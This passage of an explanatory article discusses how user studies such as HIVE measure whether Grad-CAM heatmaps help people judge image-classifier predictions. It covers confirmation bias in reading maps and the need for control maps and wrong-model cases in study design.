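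A perfectly faithful map may not help with this task, because it shows the model's evidence and not whether the label is true. In the main task in *HIVE*, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible bird species, without the names, and had to pick the correct species. They succeeded 71% of the time when the model was right but 26% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When the task was instead to pick the species the model had predicted, participants were right in 54% of the cases where the model was wrong. The maps therefore gave them some information about the model's prediction but did not help them recognize that it was wrong.

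### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. *AttributionLab* describes how it affects the reading of heatmaps. Someone who expects a network to recognise a bird by its head sees a bright head on the map and concludes that both the network and the map are working. But the network may actually use a branch, in which case the map is wrong. If the map highlights the branch, the same person may blame the method, although the map may have exposed a fault in the network.

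*HIVE* measured how readily people accept a prediction that comes with an explanation. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, participants believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones, so the maps did little to help them tell the two apart. On ImageNet the gap was larger, at 71% and 55%. Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute the high level of belief to confirmation bias, but they had no group without explanations, so participants may have tended to agree regardless of the explanations. Nguyen and colleagues did have such a group, and found that people who saw explanations generally accepted more labels. The exception was people who saw the map that ignored the classifier, who rejected more.

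Researchers can separate the effect of a map's content from the effect of having any map by showing one group random or deliberately wrong maps. Colin and colleagues' control map didn't improve predictions in the husky and fox tasks, so the gains from real maps of huskies and wolves can't come just from looking at the pictures more carefully. A better control would look like a real map, such as one the same method produced for a different photograph. If people accept as many labels with these wrong maps as with the real ones, the presence of a map is persuading them. If they also predict the model's output equally well with both, the real maps haven't taught them anything about the model.

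The test also needs cases in which the model is wrong. Otherwise, a participant could get a perfect score by recognising what is in each image and assuming that the model did too. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, so a participant who did this would have predicted only about half of its outputs.
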